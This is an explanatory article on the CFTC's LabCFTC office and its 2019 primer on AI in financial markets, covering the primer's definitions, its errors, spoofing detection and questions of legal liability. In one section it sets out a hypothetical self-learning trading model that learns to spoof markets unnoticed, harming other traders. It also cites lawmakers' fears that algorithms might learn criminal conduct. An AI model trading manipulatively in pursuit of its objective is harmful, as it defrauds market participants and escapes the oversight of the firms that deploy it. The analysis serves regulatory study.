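# LabCFTC and its 2019 primer on artificial intelligence in financial markets

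## How the CFTC set up a fintech office, 2017 to 2019

From 2017 to 2022, LabCFTC was the financial technology (fintech) office of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal agency that regulates derivatives markets. Its staff met companies building new trading and reporting tools, explained the agency's rules to them, and looked for technology the agency could use itself. They also wrote short educational slide decks called primers. A 31-slide primer from October 2019 discusses what artificial intelligence is, what firms might do with it in financial markets, and who is responsible for an AI system that acts in a regulated market.

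### The agency and its markets

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. A wheat farmer who fears that prices will drop before the harvest can sell a futures contract, which fixes a price now for delivery months later, and a miller who fears that prices will rise can buy it. Options (the right, without the duty, to trade at a set price) and swaps (an exchange of one stream of payments for another, such as a fixed interest rate for a floating one) protect against other risks in a similar way. The CFTC has always devoted much of its attention to wheat and corn. Its authority grew after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress ordered most swaps onto electronic, exchange-like platforms and required traders to clear and report them. The Georgetown law professor Chris Brummer tells that history in his prologue to *FinTech Innovation* (2017), a paper by Daniel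 Gorfine, LabCFTC's first director.

The CFTC reaches these markets mainly through its registrants, the firms and people that must follow its rules because they have registered with it. They include exchanges, brokers, and clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and guarantee the trade. J. Christopher Giancarlo (2018), then the agency's chairman, told the House Agriculture Committee that a registered exchange must make sure its bitcoin futures are not easy to manipulate, and that a clearing house must see that traders put up enough margin, the deposit that covers their losses. Registration also gives an exchange some freedom, since it can list a new contract on a day's notice by certifying for itself that the contract complies with the law (*Written Testimony of Daniel S. Gorfine*, 2018). A firm that only supplies a registrant with software does not have to register.

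### The launch of May 2017

In *LabCFTC*, the speech that launched the office, Giancarlo (2017) said automated trading made up as much as 70 percent of regulated futures markets. The CFTC's chief economist had examined more than 1.5 billion transactions on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and found that automated trading accounted for 60 to 80 percent in financial futures and 40 to 50 percent in many energy and metals contracts. The rulebook, however, still used the terms "floor traders" and "floor brokers", which dated from when people shouted orders in trading pits.

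Under Giancarlo's Democratic predecessor, Tim Massad, an internal CFTC working group had already begun to meet fintech companies, according to *U.S. lawmakers aim to foster fintech in derivatives markets* (2018), an article from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. In January 2017 Giancarlo asked an adviser, Jeff Bandman, to work out which rules needed updating, how the agency could use new technology, and what part it should play in promoting fintech. According to the CFTC (2017), the commission unanimously approved the resulting office, LabCFTC, on 17 May. Giancarlo presented it that evening in New York, where it was based.

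He gave LabCFTC two aims. Through a programme called GuidePoint, it would offer firms more certainty about the rules, so that they would bring useful inventions to market. It would also find technology to help the CFTC do its own job, under a programme called CFTC 2.0.

GuidePoint was an email address that firms could write to free of charge. A staff member, whom Giancarlo called a "case officer", then found the right specialists inside the agency. Start-ups, banks, foreign companies and trade groups could all use it if their idea had a clear connection to CFTC markets. Staff also held "office hours" in New York, Chicago, Washington, Boston and Silicon Valley. Gorfine said they had met more than 100 organisations by November 2017 and about 200 by July 2018.

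Under the terms on the CFTC's *GuidePoint* page, staff could point a firm to rules and past letters, explain which factors the agency weighs under a given regulation, and discuss how the rules might apply to a new business model. They could not give legal advice, and nothing they told a firm bound the CFTC. The terms also ruled out estoppel, so a firm facing an enforcement case could not use encouragement from GuidePoint staff as a defense. A firm that wanted protection needed a no-action letter, in which staff agree not to recommend enforcement against the activity described, or a formal exemption or interpretation. GuidePoint would explain how to request one, but the ordinary divisions handled the request under their usual procedure. For this reason, a law firm memo, Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Launches LabCFTC FinTech Initiative* (2017), described GuidePoint to clients as an "inquiry facilitator".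 Anything a firm handed over became an agency record, which could be released under a freedom of information request unless an exemption applied.

That was a limited offer from an office whose first aim was certainty, but it was probably still useful to a start-up that did not know which division to call.

Under CFTC 2.0, LabCFTC's inward-facing strand, the agency planned to study particular uses of new technology and create a walled-off workspace where staff could experiment. Giancarlo's examples included "regulator nodes", connections through which an agency could read transactions directly from a shared ledger. The agency also planned prize competitions for 2018 and asked the public for ideas that April, but the first competition, Project Streetlamp, did not come until 2020, according to the CFTC's list of events. By late 2017 Gorfine had added a third strand, DigitalReg, to teach the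 agency's staff about fintech and to work with other regulators. In February 2018 the CFTC signed a cooperation arrangement with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, whose innovation programme Giancarlo had praised as a model.

### The argument over innovation offices

Giancarlo said the CFTC knew its rules were old but did not know which ones most needed changing. His best argument for the office was that if staff met enough innovators, they would hear about the same few rules repeatedly, and the agency would know which to prioritize.

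Gorfine added that financial regulation works through gatekeepers such as brokers, exchanges and banks, while much of fintech tries to go around them or change what they do. An app can also gain hundreds of thousands of users while a rule is still in draft. A regulator who waits for the new business to appear in the old categories may therefore act too late. Agencies usually publish a draft rule, collect comments and then decide, which Brummer called high-stakes, "one-shot" rulemaking. He argued that this produces little new information about a technology that few people yet understand, and that a bad decision can stay in the rulebook for years. He added two conditions, that the experiment must not create loopholes for untested technology and that it must have a budget for proper oversight. Brummer and Yadav (2019), in *Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma*, argue that a regulator who wants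 clear rules, market integrity and innovation can usually get only two of the three.

By then, such outreach had become the most common way for financial regulators to accommodate innovation, according to *Supporting Financial Innovation Through Flexible Regulation* (2019), a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF. The Cornell law professor Saule Omarova criticizes this approach in *Dealing with Disruption* (2020), where she lists LabCFTC among the hubs through which agencies prioritize cooperating with industry, learning from it and assisting it. She argues that regulators avoid assertive action for fear of "stifling" innovation, and that they judge each product by what it does for the parties to a transaction. As a result, in her view, they miss the larger effect, which is that new technology multiplies the private sector's power to create and trade risk without multiplying the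 public's power to contain it.

Hilary Allen (2025), a law professor at American University, disputes the premise that the innovations are worth accommodating. In *Fintech and Techno-Solutionism* she argues that fintech firms often gain their edge by avoiding rules rather than by having better technology. Her clearest example is crypto. Blockchains are slow and costly by design, so a crypto payment business may look efficient because it skips the money-laundering checks that a bank must carry out. On the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, Allen (2024) warned that harm can thrive under "accommodative inaction" and proposed making firms convince regulators that their business models will not do too much harm to the public. In another post, Allen (2024) extended the warning to AI, where many portfolio managers making the same machine-driven error at once could threaten financial stability.

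This matters for Giancarlo's priority list. A rule that many firms complain about may be obsolete or may be doing its job, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of complaints.

Gorfine replied in his testimony that hasty rules tend to miss their target, and that a regulator can support useful technology while pursuing people who do harm with it. Giancarlo could cite a series of virtual currency fraud cases that the CFTC had brought within a few months. But Omarova expressly excludes such cases because her complaint is about policy for the market as a whole. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a better defence in a speech quoted in Kutler's *Regulators and Innovation* (2022), arguing that too much caution can lock in the market power of the dominant firms. This is a real harm that critics of regulators' closeness to industry should care about.

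The charge of loopholes mostly does not apply to LabCFTC, because it had no power to shield firms from enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, proposed in 2018 to shield firms in its testing scheme from enforcement for two years. Under a new director, the bureau later judged its innovation office ineffective and replaced it. The charge that LabCFTC heard chiefly from people with something to sell is harder to dismiss. Gorfine's figures give the number of meetings but not how many led to a no-action letter or a changed rule.

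### What the lab could not test

LabCFTC could do very little testing. Giancarlo told Congress in July 2018 that the CFTC "lacks the legal authority" to work with outside companies in a research and testing environment. Gorfine explained to FIA that the obstacles were gift and procurement rules. If a company lent the agency a working version of a shared ledger to show how it could handle regulatory reporting, the software would count as a thing of value, and so as a gift to a regulator, which the law restricts tightly. If the agency tried to buy the software instead, staff would be expected under procurement rules to write a specification and purchase a finished product, when they only wanted to try something out and learn from it. The Bank of England was already running trials of this kind.

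Representative Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, introduced a bill in June 2018 to lift both limits. It would have allowed gifts of data and software, required an annual report to Congress, and expired after five years. Some members worried that the bill lacked safeguards against irresponsible companies and that other agencies would ask for the same exemption. Scott tried again in 2021 with the *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Research and Development Modernization Act*. ProPublica's *H.R.4337* page records no major action on it after August of that year.

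He introduced another version, the *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Research and Development Modernization Act of 2025*, on 10 December 2025, with Kristen McDonald Rivet as co-sponsor. Its drafting reflected the worry about closeness to industry. The bill would let the CFTC make research agreements outside the procurement rules, but only under a research plan and where an ordinary contract would not be suitable. The CFTC could also borrow technology that is not commercially available, but would have to tell the agriculture committees of both houses within 14 days and return the technology after use. It would have to refuse any loan that might compromise its fairness or look like an endorsement. Its power to accept such loans would expire on 1 October 2031.

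### Primers and "quantitative regulation"

Publishing needed no new law. Gorfine planned the primers as a series in a common format, which would explain a technology, the CFTC's role in overseeing it, and its risks. LabCFTC issued four:

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2017 | Virtual currencies such as bitcoin |
| November 2018 | Smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically |
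| 24 October 2019 | Artificial intelligence in financial markets |
| 17 December 2020 | Digital assets, a broader category that takes in virtual currencies and other digital forms of value or ownership |

LabCFTC's first primer answered questions that kept coming up in office hours. Announcing the second, on smart contracts, Gorfine said that such contracts were driving further automation in CFTC markets (Finextra, *CFTC releases Primer on Smart Contracts*). The CFTC (2020) said that the fourth built on the first. The primers did not state official policy, but Gorfine hoped they would give the market more certainty and a rough idea of the agency's thinking.

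The fullest statement of that thinking on AI before the primer was Chairman Giancarlo's speech *Quantitative Regulation* (Giancarlo, 2018), given at a fintech conference at Georgetown on 7 November 2018. He said the CFTC had to become a "quantitative regulator". He argued that all market activity is now recorded as data, so simple automation can take over repetitive work such as matching and processing trades. Machine learning goes further, he said, because it can sort the data without being given rules in advance and find connections that a human analyst might miss. The CFTC's enforcement division was already exploring such techniques, and Giancarlo imagined systems that would flag dangerous concentrations of risk or likely manipulation for staff to investigate. He insisted that the machines would support human judgement. He also admitted that the agency's existing capacity was struggling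 to keep up, and he wanted a separate data office under a chief data officer.

He also suggested "agile regulation", which he compared to a digital speed limit that drops in the rain and rises when the road is empty. A regulator with live data could similarly measure whether its rules achieve their purpose and adjust them.

Most of this concerns AI as a tool for the regulator. Giancarlo said less about regulated firms' use of AI, and his remarks on it were not quite consistent. He expected that firms could program their machines with rules that ensure compliance, but he had just described machine learning as a technique that works without prescribed rules. He also raised the problem of "explainability", whether anyone can say why a system reached its conclusion, but did not resolve it.

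### October 2019

Heath Tarbert succeeded Giancarlo in July 2019. On 10 October he named Melissa Netram, a policy executive from the software company Intuit, as LabCFTC's director. On 24 October he told the agency's second annual fintech conference that LabCFTC would become an independent operating office and report directly to him. The CFTC (2019) published the AI primer the same day. Kutler (2019) reported in *CFTC Raises Status of Its Tech Lab* that the agency also joined the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of 50 regulators, alongside three other US agencies.

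Until then LabCFTC had been part of the Office of General Counsel. Gorfine had defended that arrangement as a way to keep innovation work connected to existing rules, and Brummer had considered it a safeguard of proper procedure. Tarbert gave up some of these advantages to raise the office's standing. He wanted it to play a larger part as the CFTC wrote rules for new products, and he thought this required attention from the leaders of the agency, which had about 700 people.

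The programme for the CFTC's *Fintech Forward 2019* conference included two panels on AI. The first covered promising uses, and the second, which closed the day, was about who is responsible when an AI-powered trading algorithm or reporting system "goes rogue": the firm that uses it, the company that provides it, or the developer who built it.

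## What the October 2019 primer says about AI and its uses

The CFTC's *A Primer on Artificial Intelligence in Financial Markets* has 31 slides, most with only a few bullet points or a diagram. The CFTC intended it for "market participants, consumers, and the public". It first explains what AI is and what financial firms might do with it. The middle part covers the CFTC's role, sketches four applications and raises the question of who is legally responsible for an AI system. The last part lists risks and principles for developers. The primer has no figures on how many firms used AI in 2019 or how well it worked for them.

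A disclaimer on the first slide calls the deck an educational tool that does not state official policy or limit what the CFTC may decide later. The agency also declined to endorse any product and warned that including an example in the slides was not a finding that the CFTC had jurisdiction over it. Building a system to match one of the diagrams would therefore give a firm no legal protection.

### What LabCFTC meant by AI

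LabCFTC took its definition of AI from Merriam-Webster, "the simulation of intelligent behavior in computers". It then described a range from general to specialised intelligence. A general intelligence could adapt to any job and apply what it had learned in one field to another, while a specialised intelligence beats people at a particular task but is of little use elsewhere. The CFTC wrote that general intelligence did not yet exist and that, for "the present and foreseeable future", developers were concentrating on specialised systems, often to assist people who would still oversee them.

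Later developments have undermined this view. By late 2026 the leading AI companies' main products were general-purpose models, and a single model could write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

LabCFTC also sorted AI into three classes. In an expert system, developers write the rules that determine which output follows from which input. In machine learning, the system derives its rules from data. Deep learning is a type of machine learning that can find more complicated patterns. A program that raises an alert whenever a trader cancels 95 percent of their large orders would be an expert system, while one that derived warning signs from past cases would use machine learning.

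The primer's account of deep learning is muddled. LabCFTC credited deep learning with "context sensitivity" and wrote that it can use reinforcement learning to extract higher-level features from data, but never mentioned neural networks, which define deep learning. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers that extract these features. Reinforcement learning is a way of adjusting those numbers through trial, error and reward.

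AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, combines the two to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. LabCFTC used it as a case study. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, a December 2018 paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes the method. AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The program uses both to search ahead and choose a move. It learns by playing against itself and adjusting the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual results and its probabilities closer to the moves ranked highest in the search.

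Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat, is closer to an expert system because strong players and programmers handcrafted its method of judging positions. Stockfish searched about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 60,000, probably because AlphaZero's network let it concentrate on the promising moves.

LabCFTC gave three reasons for AI's growth. Sensors, satellites and digital records had produced far more data for systems to learn from, and cloud storage had made it easier to access. Computing power had grown while its cost fell, and manufacturers had begun to make chips specifically for AI. Free software such as TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, let developers avoid starting from scratch.

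### Mistakes in the history

The slide on AlphaZero, "Four Hours to Master Chess", gets several facts wrong. It dates AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish to 2016, but DeepMind announced the result in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero had won 28 of 100 games, drawn 72 and lost none. The wrong year probably comes from Stockfish's title as the 2016 computer chess champion.

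LabCFTC also wrote, incorrectly, that AlphaZero had beaten a human world champion in each of its three games. AlphaZero's opponents in these matches were all programs: Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Zero in Go. LabCFTC may have been thinking of AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that beat the Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind (2018) mentions that win in its account of AlphaZero.

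The four-hour figure is partly right. AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish after four hours of training, but the version that Silver and colleagues entered in their later 1,000-game match had trained for about nine. It won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Both training times are misleading without mention of the hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games, so four hours of training took 20,000 hours of chip time. That supports LabCFTC's point about computing power better than the slide's title does.

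The quotation from Alan Turing is also doubtful. LabCFTC attributed to his 1950 paper a sentence in which a computer counts as intelligent if it can fool a person into thinking it is human. The sentence does not appear in Turing (1950), *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. It circulates widely, and the University of St Andrews' *Quotations Alan Turing* lists it without a source. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. He did not offer this forecast as a definition of intelligence.

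Two other quotations have similar problems. According to LabCFTC, the Dartmouth conference's 1956 mission statement was that a machine can in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) called this a "conjecture" on which the study would proceed. Their proposal already used the term "artificial intelligence", which LabCFTC dated to 1956. The primer credits its definition of machine learning to the computer scientist Arthur Samuel in 1959, but the definition is a later paraphrase according to *Arthur Lee Samuel*, a biographical web page.

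The larger mistakes make AI look more accomplished, or better understood, than it was. Someone could have caught them in an afternoon by checking the original papers. None of the mistakes affects what LabCFTC wrote about the CFTC's rules.

### Ten uses and eleven benefits

LabCFTC listed ten areas in which financial firms could use AI:

- trading, including automated investment advice, estimates of market mood from text, and the routing of orders
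- risk management, such as setting margin and detecting fraud
- risk assessment and hedging
- saving energy and computing power
- "RegTech", meaning technology for compliance and oversight, such as surveillance
- compliance, including identity checks and anti-money-laundering work
- record-keeping, such as trade histories drawn from voice and text
- data processing and analytics
- cybersecurity and resilience
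- customer service

The categories overlap, since regulatory reporting appears under both RegTech and compliance. LabCFTC did not rank them, although their risks differ greatly. A poor trading system can lose a firm's money in seconds, while a poor customer service system annoys people. The list was still in use years later, when Johnson (2024) repeated its wording in *Opening Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at FIA L&C Panel*.

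LabCFTC listed eleven benefits of AI and gave no evidence for any of them. AI would speed up transactions, cut out unnecessary manual work and free people for harder tasks. It would also find trends in large pools of data, make new business models possible and improve people's experience at work and elsewhere. Customers could open accounts more easily, and AI might make finance more inclusive by countering human bias. The remaining benefits listed are better compliance, better risk management and less fraud and manipulation.

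The primer's boldest claim is that AI systems should not tire, make computational errors or "make ad hoc or subjective judgments". In 1950, Turing distinguished two kinds of machine error. An error of functioning happens when a fault stops a machine from working as designed. An error of conclusion happens when a machine works as designed and still gives a false answer, which he thought was bound to happen occasionally if it drew general conclusions from examples. Machine learning draws conclusions this way, so a system can do its arithmetic perfectly and still accuse the wrong trader or repeat a bias in its data. LabCFTC knew this, but its warning that data may be "corrupt, biased, or incomplete" comes fifteen slides after the claim.

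### Compliance, oversight and systemic risk

For compliance, LabCFTC imagined that regulators would publish machine-readable rulebooks, with "semantic tagging" to label what each passage means. A tag might identify the kind of firm a rule covers or the deadline for a report. When a firm made a trade, its system would find the rules that applied from each regulator, check the trade against them and produce the report. It could also calculate margin, archive records and confirm that the firm kept customers' money separate from its own.

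Tagging would suit deadlines and numerical limits. A rule that depends on good faith is harder to tag, because whoever writes the tag has to decide what the rule means, and a mistake would affect every firm that relied on it. LabCFTC did not discuss who would write the tags. Much of the checking would count as an expert system under LabCFTC's own classification, so the idea needs less machine learning than the diagram's label "AI system" implies.

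The application to market oversight is closer to what Giancarlo had described in his 2018 speech. The CFTC would collect data from exchanges, clearing houses, brokers, dealers, large traders and databases of swap reports. An AI system would pick out important activity and use the data to build models of the market and identify sources of risk. It would then run those models on incoming data and help staff find manipulation, abusive trading and fraud.

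Systemic risk monitoring would extend this from single markets to the whole financial system. A monitoring system would combine regulators' data on transactions and accounts with public prices, news and information about who owes what to whom. It would look for correlations that had tended to come before trouble, so that officials could intervene earlier. LabCFTC compared predicting an event like the cascading defaults of 2008 to predicting the weather, because there are many variables, forecasts can diverge, and important information may be missing.

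Comparing the prediction of financial crises to weather forecasting is too generous. Weather forecasters find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, so a model can learn from thousands of results. Financial crises are rare and differ from one another, so a model has few examples to learn from, and a correlation from calm years may fail in a panic. Even a correct warning would not show officials which intervention would help. AI could still be useful for the more modest job of showing them where exposures were building up.

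### The spoofing example

The most detailed application in LabCFTC's primer is detecting spoofing, the placing of orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone fills them, usually to move the price. The CFTC illustrated it with about five seconds of an invented order book, the list of prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell.

The market price starts at around 999. The spoofer places a large buy order at 997, which raises the total quantity bid at that price from 20 contracts to 100.

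The order is too far below the market for anyone to fill it at once, but other traders can see it, and it looks like strong demand. They raise their bids, and the price rises. The spoofer sells at 1000 (a futures trader can sell first and buy back later) and immediately cancels the large buy order.

The spoofer then does the reverse, placing a large sell order at 1003 that raises the quantity there from 25 contracts to 100. This looks like heavy supply, so the price falls. The spoofer buys back at 999 and cancels the sell order. The profit is only one point per contract, but a program can repeat the trick many times a day.

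LabCFTC proposed that an AI system could train on market data, develop a model of such behaviour and watch for it around the clock. It gave no accuracy figures, although a later slide lists false positives and false negatives among the things developers should measure. False positives matter a great deal when the offence is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than the CFTC's, that a market produces 1,000,000 order sequences, of which 100 are spoofing, and that a detector catches 99 percent of the spoofing and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It would correctly flag 99 sequences and wrongly flag 9,999.

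| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For even half of them to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 innocent sequences. The detector would still be useful, because it cuts the number of sequences staff have to examine by 99 percent and misses only one case. But if an agency accused a trader after every alarm, it would nearly always accuse an innocent one.

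Investigators can improve their odds of finding real spoofing by looking for accounts that trigger many alarms. This works less well for market makers, firms that continually quote prices to both buyers and sellers and cancel their orders as the market moves. If the detector wrongly flags a market maker's honest strategy as spoofing once, it will probably do so every day.

More accuracy would not settle the legal question either, because the law depends on intent. Congress defined spoofing in 2010 as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", and the legal reference site FindLaw still showed that wording in August 2026. Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority*, recklessness is not enough to count as spoofing, and a trader who cancels as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing. FIA had warned that unless the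 CFTC also required an intent to manipulate, the new prohibitions would cover legitimate practices that were "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned ones. The agency refused to add that requirement, so it has to prove that a trader meant to cancel, but not that the trader meant to move the price.

The order book on LabCFTC's slide cannot prove whether the trader wanted the order filled. A trader who really wanted 100 contracts at 997 might withdraw the order after the price moved away, and the numbers on the screen would be the same. An investigator needs other evidence, such as the trader's messages, the instructions behind a trading program, or a long record of the trader cancelling large orders as soon as a small order on the other side fills.

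## The regulatory questions the primer raised in 2019

If an AI system develops a spoofing strategy on its own, investigators may find no message or programmed instruction that shows intent. In the primer, LabCFTC set out the legal principles that would apply to such a case, though it did not analyze one. It also included a longer list of questions that it left open.

### What the CFTC had already decided

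The CFTC wrote that it regulates derivatives activity, not particular technologies. A firm that reports its trades late therefore breaks the same rule whether a clerk or a neural network prepared the report. Registrants remain responsible for compliance when they use AI or hire another firm that uses it. An AI system may do regulated work only on behalf of a registrant and under that registrant's direction, so it could not act as a futures broker without a registered firm directing it.

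The CFTC already treated other outside suppliers this way. A broker that outsources its record-keeping is responsible for missing records, and the agency does not separately regulate the provider that lost them. Under this approach, the CFTC does not need to define AI in its rules, and investigators have one firm to hold accountable. But the approach works only if the registrant can actually direct the system. LabCFTC conceded that more capable AI could "blur traditional boundaries", but it did not explain what counts as direction. A firm that can only switch a model off, for example, has some control over it but hardly directs its trades.

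### Open questions, risks and principles

LabCFTC asked on three separate slides who is responsible for AI. It had partly answered the question by naming the registrant, so the CFTC knows whom to pursue, but it left open whether a vendor or developer should also be responsible for anything. LabCFTC also asked what safeguards firms need for their data and for recovering from failures, whether some form of licensing or certification might be appropriate, and how anyone should supervise AI systems "as they learn and evolve".

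Licensing and supervision are harder to separate than the slides suggest. A licence is normally based on a single test, and a model that keeps learning may behave differently a month later. A regulator could require a new test after every update, forbid learning between tests, or monitor what the model does in the market. LabCFTC did not choose among these options or discuss their drawbacks.

It sorted the dangers of AI into five kinds of risk:

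| Risk | What LabCFTC asked |
|---|---|
| Operational | How can firms make sure that AI systems work as intended? |
| Economic | How can anyone limit the harm to workers and other parts of the economy? |
| Trust | What will keep the public's trust when systems handle personal data? |
| Accountability | Who is responsible when something goes wrong, and what rules apply to data? |
| Security | Which safeguards will protect systems from attack? |

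The CFTC could do little about the economic risk, since it has no authority over whom firms hire. On another slide, LabCFTC told firms to ensure their AI systems do not create or worsen systemic risk. No firm can do this alone, because the danger depends on what other firms' systems do at the same time. LabCFTC addressed this problem more directly when it asked how a growing set of AI systems would interact and who would deal with the unintended consequences.

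The primer's principles for developers were sensible but loose. LabCFTC said developers should consider how far a system can explain its output, and measure its accuracy, false positives and false negatives. They should test it rigorously before launch and keep testing it in use, protect it from manipulation, and plan for its failure. They should also consider how it connects to other systems, where its data comes from, and whether people can review and correct data about themselves. LabCFTC set no minimum for any of this, so it would be hard to say that a firm had fallen short.

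### A rented model that learns to spoof

A hypothetical example shows how far the registrant principle extends. A registered commodity trading advisor, a firm that trades futures for clients, rents a model from an unregistered software vendor, which has set it to maximise profit and keep learning from its results. By chance, the model trades in the spoofing pattern from LabCFTC's slide. The profit makes it more likely to repeat the pattern, and within weeks it is doing so all day. Nobody at either company programmed the pattern or has noticed it.

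The principle clearly applies to the advisor, which cannot excuse itself by blaming the vendor, but it is less clear what the advisor has done wrong. The ban on spoofing applies to anyone who trades, registered or not, but it depends on intent. Gregory Scopino, who taught law at Cornell while working as a lawyer at the CFTC, points out in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2014) that the law attributes a guilty state of mind only to humans. Orders that would be illegal if a person placed them could therefore be legal if a self-learning system placed them independently. The full article of the same name (Scopino, 2016) cites a real trading system, Citigroup's Dagger, which one of the bank's executives had called "self-learning".

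The CFTC could instead accuse the advisor of manipulation under a 2011 rule that the agency believes requires only recklessness. Yeres and Houck, writing for the law firm Clifford Chance, call that view "highly questionable" when the trades themselves are genuine. Even if the CFTC is right, it would have to show a departure from ordinary care so extreme that the advisor must almost certainly have known what was happening. An advisor that ignored weeks of warnings might meet that standard, but one that monitored the model reasonably well and missed the pattern would not.

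Scopino's better route is the CFTC's Regulation 166.3, which requires registrants to supervise their employees diligently. As he reads the cases, courts and the agency ask whether the registrant acted with reasonable prudence, which is close to a negligence test. The CFTC had already used the rule against foreign exchange dealers whose trading platforms systematically disadvantaged customers, because the dealers had failed to supervise the staff who programmed and maintained those platforms. The CFTC could ask whether the advisor's employees tested the model's updates, checked its cancellations and could stop it, without proving that anyone wanted to deceive the market.

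A negligence test also corrects a bad incentive. Under a rule based only on intent, a firm might be safer knowing little about its own model, because investigators have much less evidence of intent when the advisor's staff never look for the pattern than when they spot it and leave the model running.

However, other traders who lost money to the model cannot sue under Regulation 166.3, and the regulation does not cover the vendor, whose engineers chose the model's objective and probably understand it best. The CFTC could pursue a vendor that knowingly helped a client to spoof, but in this case nobody knew. The vendor could rent the same model to ten other firms, each of which would have to discover the problem for itself.

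The outcome is worse if the customer is a firm that trades only its own money, because many such firms do not have to register. *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading* (Massad, 2015) gave a staff estimate that unregistered traders with direct electronic access to exchanges did roughly 35 percent of futures trading. If one of these traders rented the model, neither company would have a duty to supervise under Regulation 166.3.

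Scopino wanted more of these traders to be registered and trading algorithms to have identifiers. In *Preparing Financial Regulation for the Second Machine Age* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), he noted that the CFTC's screening process would bar a person with a history of disruptive trading from the industry, but not a program with the same history. An identifier would help investigators connect the vendor's eleven customers, though it would help less if each customer's copy had since learned something different.

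### What lawmakers feared in December 2019

Six weeks after LabCFTC released the primer, a House task force on AI held a hearing on its use in capital markets. *Robots on Wall Street* (2020), the House Committee on Financial Services' transcript, includes an exchange similar to the rented-model case. Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, said he had once built an algorithm to forecast a utility business's revenues. It cut the variance of the forecasts by 90 percent, but he said, "I have no idea how it worked." He worried that trading firms would feel pressure to use the most powerful algorithms, which would also be the hardest to understand, and that one might learn to act like a criminal without anybody realising.

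Kirsten Wegner, head of the Modern Markets Initiative, which represented automated trading firms, replied that the technology was not "totally there yet" and suggested that the industry share best practices. Marcos Lopez de Prado, a Cornell professor and investment technologist, doubted that opaque models were even the most powerful. He argued that competition removes most easy profits from financial markets, so the data contains little signal and a lot of noise, and a black box can easily treat noise as signal. If he was right, firms had a financial reason to prefer models they could understand. That would reduce Casten's problem, except when a model had found a pattern that really was profitable, such as spoofing.

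The task force's chairman, Bill Foster, raised the 2010 flash crash, in which prices fell and recovered within minutes, and later "mini" crashes. He also feared that AI would concentrate trading in a few firms with the most data. Lopez de Prado said some academics did not mind this, because the surviving high-speed traders earned thin profits and operated like utilities. But he accepted that one firm's failure could set off a domino effect.

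Much of the hearing was about jobs. Foster cited a forecast that technology would eliminate about 200,000 American banking jobs over a decade. Charlton McIlwain of New York University warned that Black and Latino workers, already scarce in finance, were most at risk. He also offered evidence that AI may not remove human bias. In a study of mortgage lending, an algorithmic system discriminated 40 percent less than lenders who met applicants in person, but it still charged Black and Latino borrowers more.

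Martina Rejsjo, who headed market surveillance at Nasdaq, said her team used more than 40 algorithms in real time, but these looked for known patterns, and manipulators could hide in the growing volume of data. Nasdaq had begun training an AI system on examples of spoofing and then adapting it to other kinds of abuse, with people checking its output. LabCFTC had proposed a similar use of AI for regulators.

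Most of the fears raised at the hearing were about the future. Rebecca Fender of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, said only about 10 percent of investment professionals were using AI or machine learning in their investment process. Barry Loudermilk, the task force's senior Republican, raised the more immediate concern that regulators might demand the source code of trading programs without a subpoena. Wegner agreed and recalled an earlier proposal for a government repository of such code.

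### Regulation Automated Trading

She was almost certainly referring to Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which the CFTC had proposed in 2015 and not yet formally withdrawn. The primer did not mention the proposal, although it was the agency's most detailed attempt to define firms' obligations to the market when machines place their orders. *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) reported that automated systems had taken part in at least 38 percent of futures volume even in agricultural products.

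The proposal would have required trading firms, their clearing brokers and exchanges each to apply risk controls to automated orders, such as limits on order size and on the number of messages a program could send. Firms would have had to test their programs and monitor them during trading. Unregistered traders would have had to register if they used algorithms and had direct electronic access, which would have closed part of the gap in the rented-model case. The most controversial part concerned source code. Firms would have had to keep all code used in live trading, including every change, for five years and show it to CFTC or Justice Department staff on request, according to *Proposed CFTC Regulation To Impact Algorithmic Trading and Traders*, a memo from the law firm Katten.

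Massad, then chairman, defended the proposal by arguing that one faulty algorithm could cause serious trouble regardless of the firm's size. In the stock market, for example, the securities firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a coding error.

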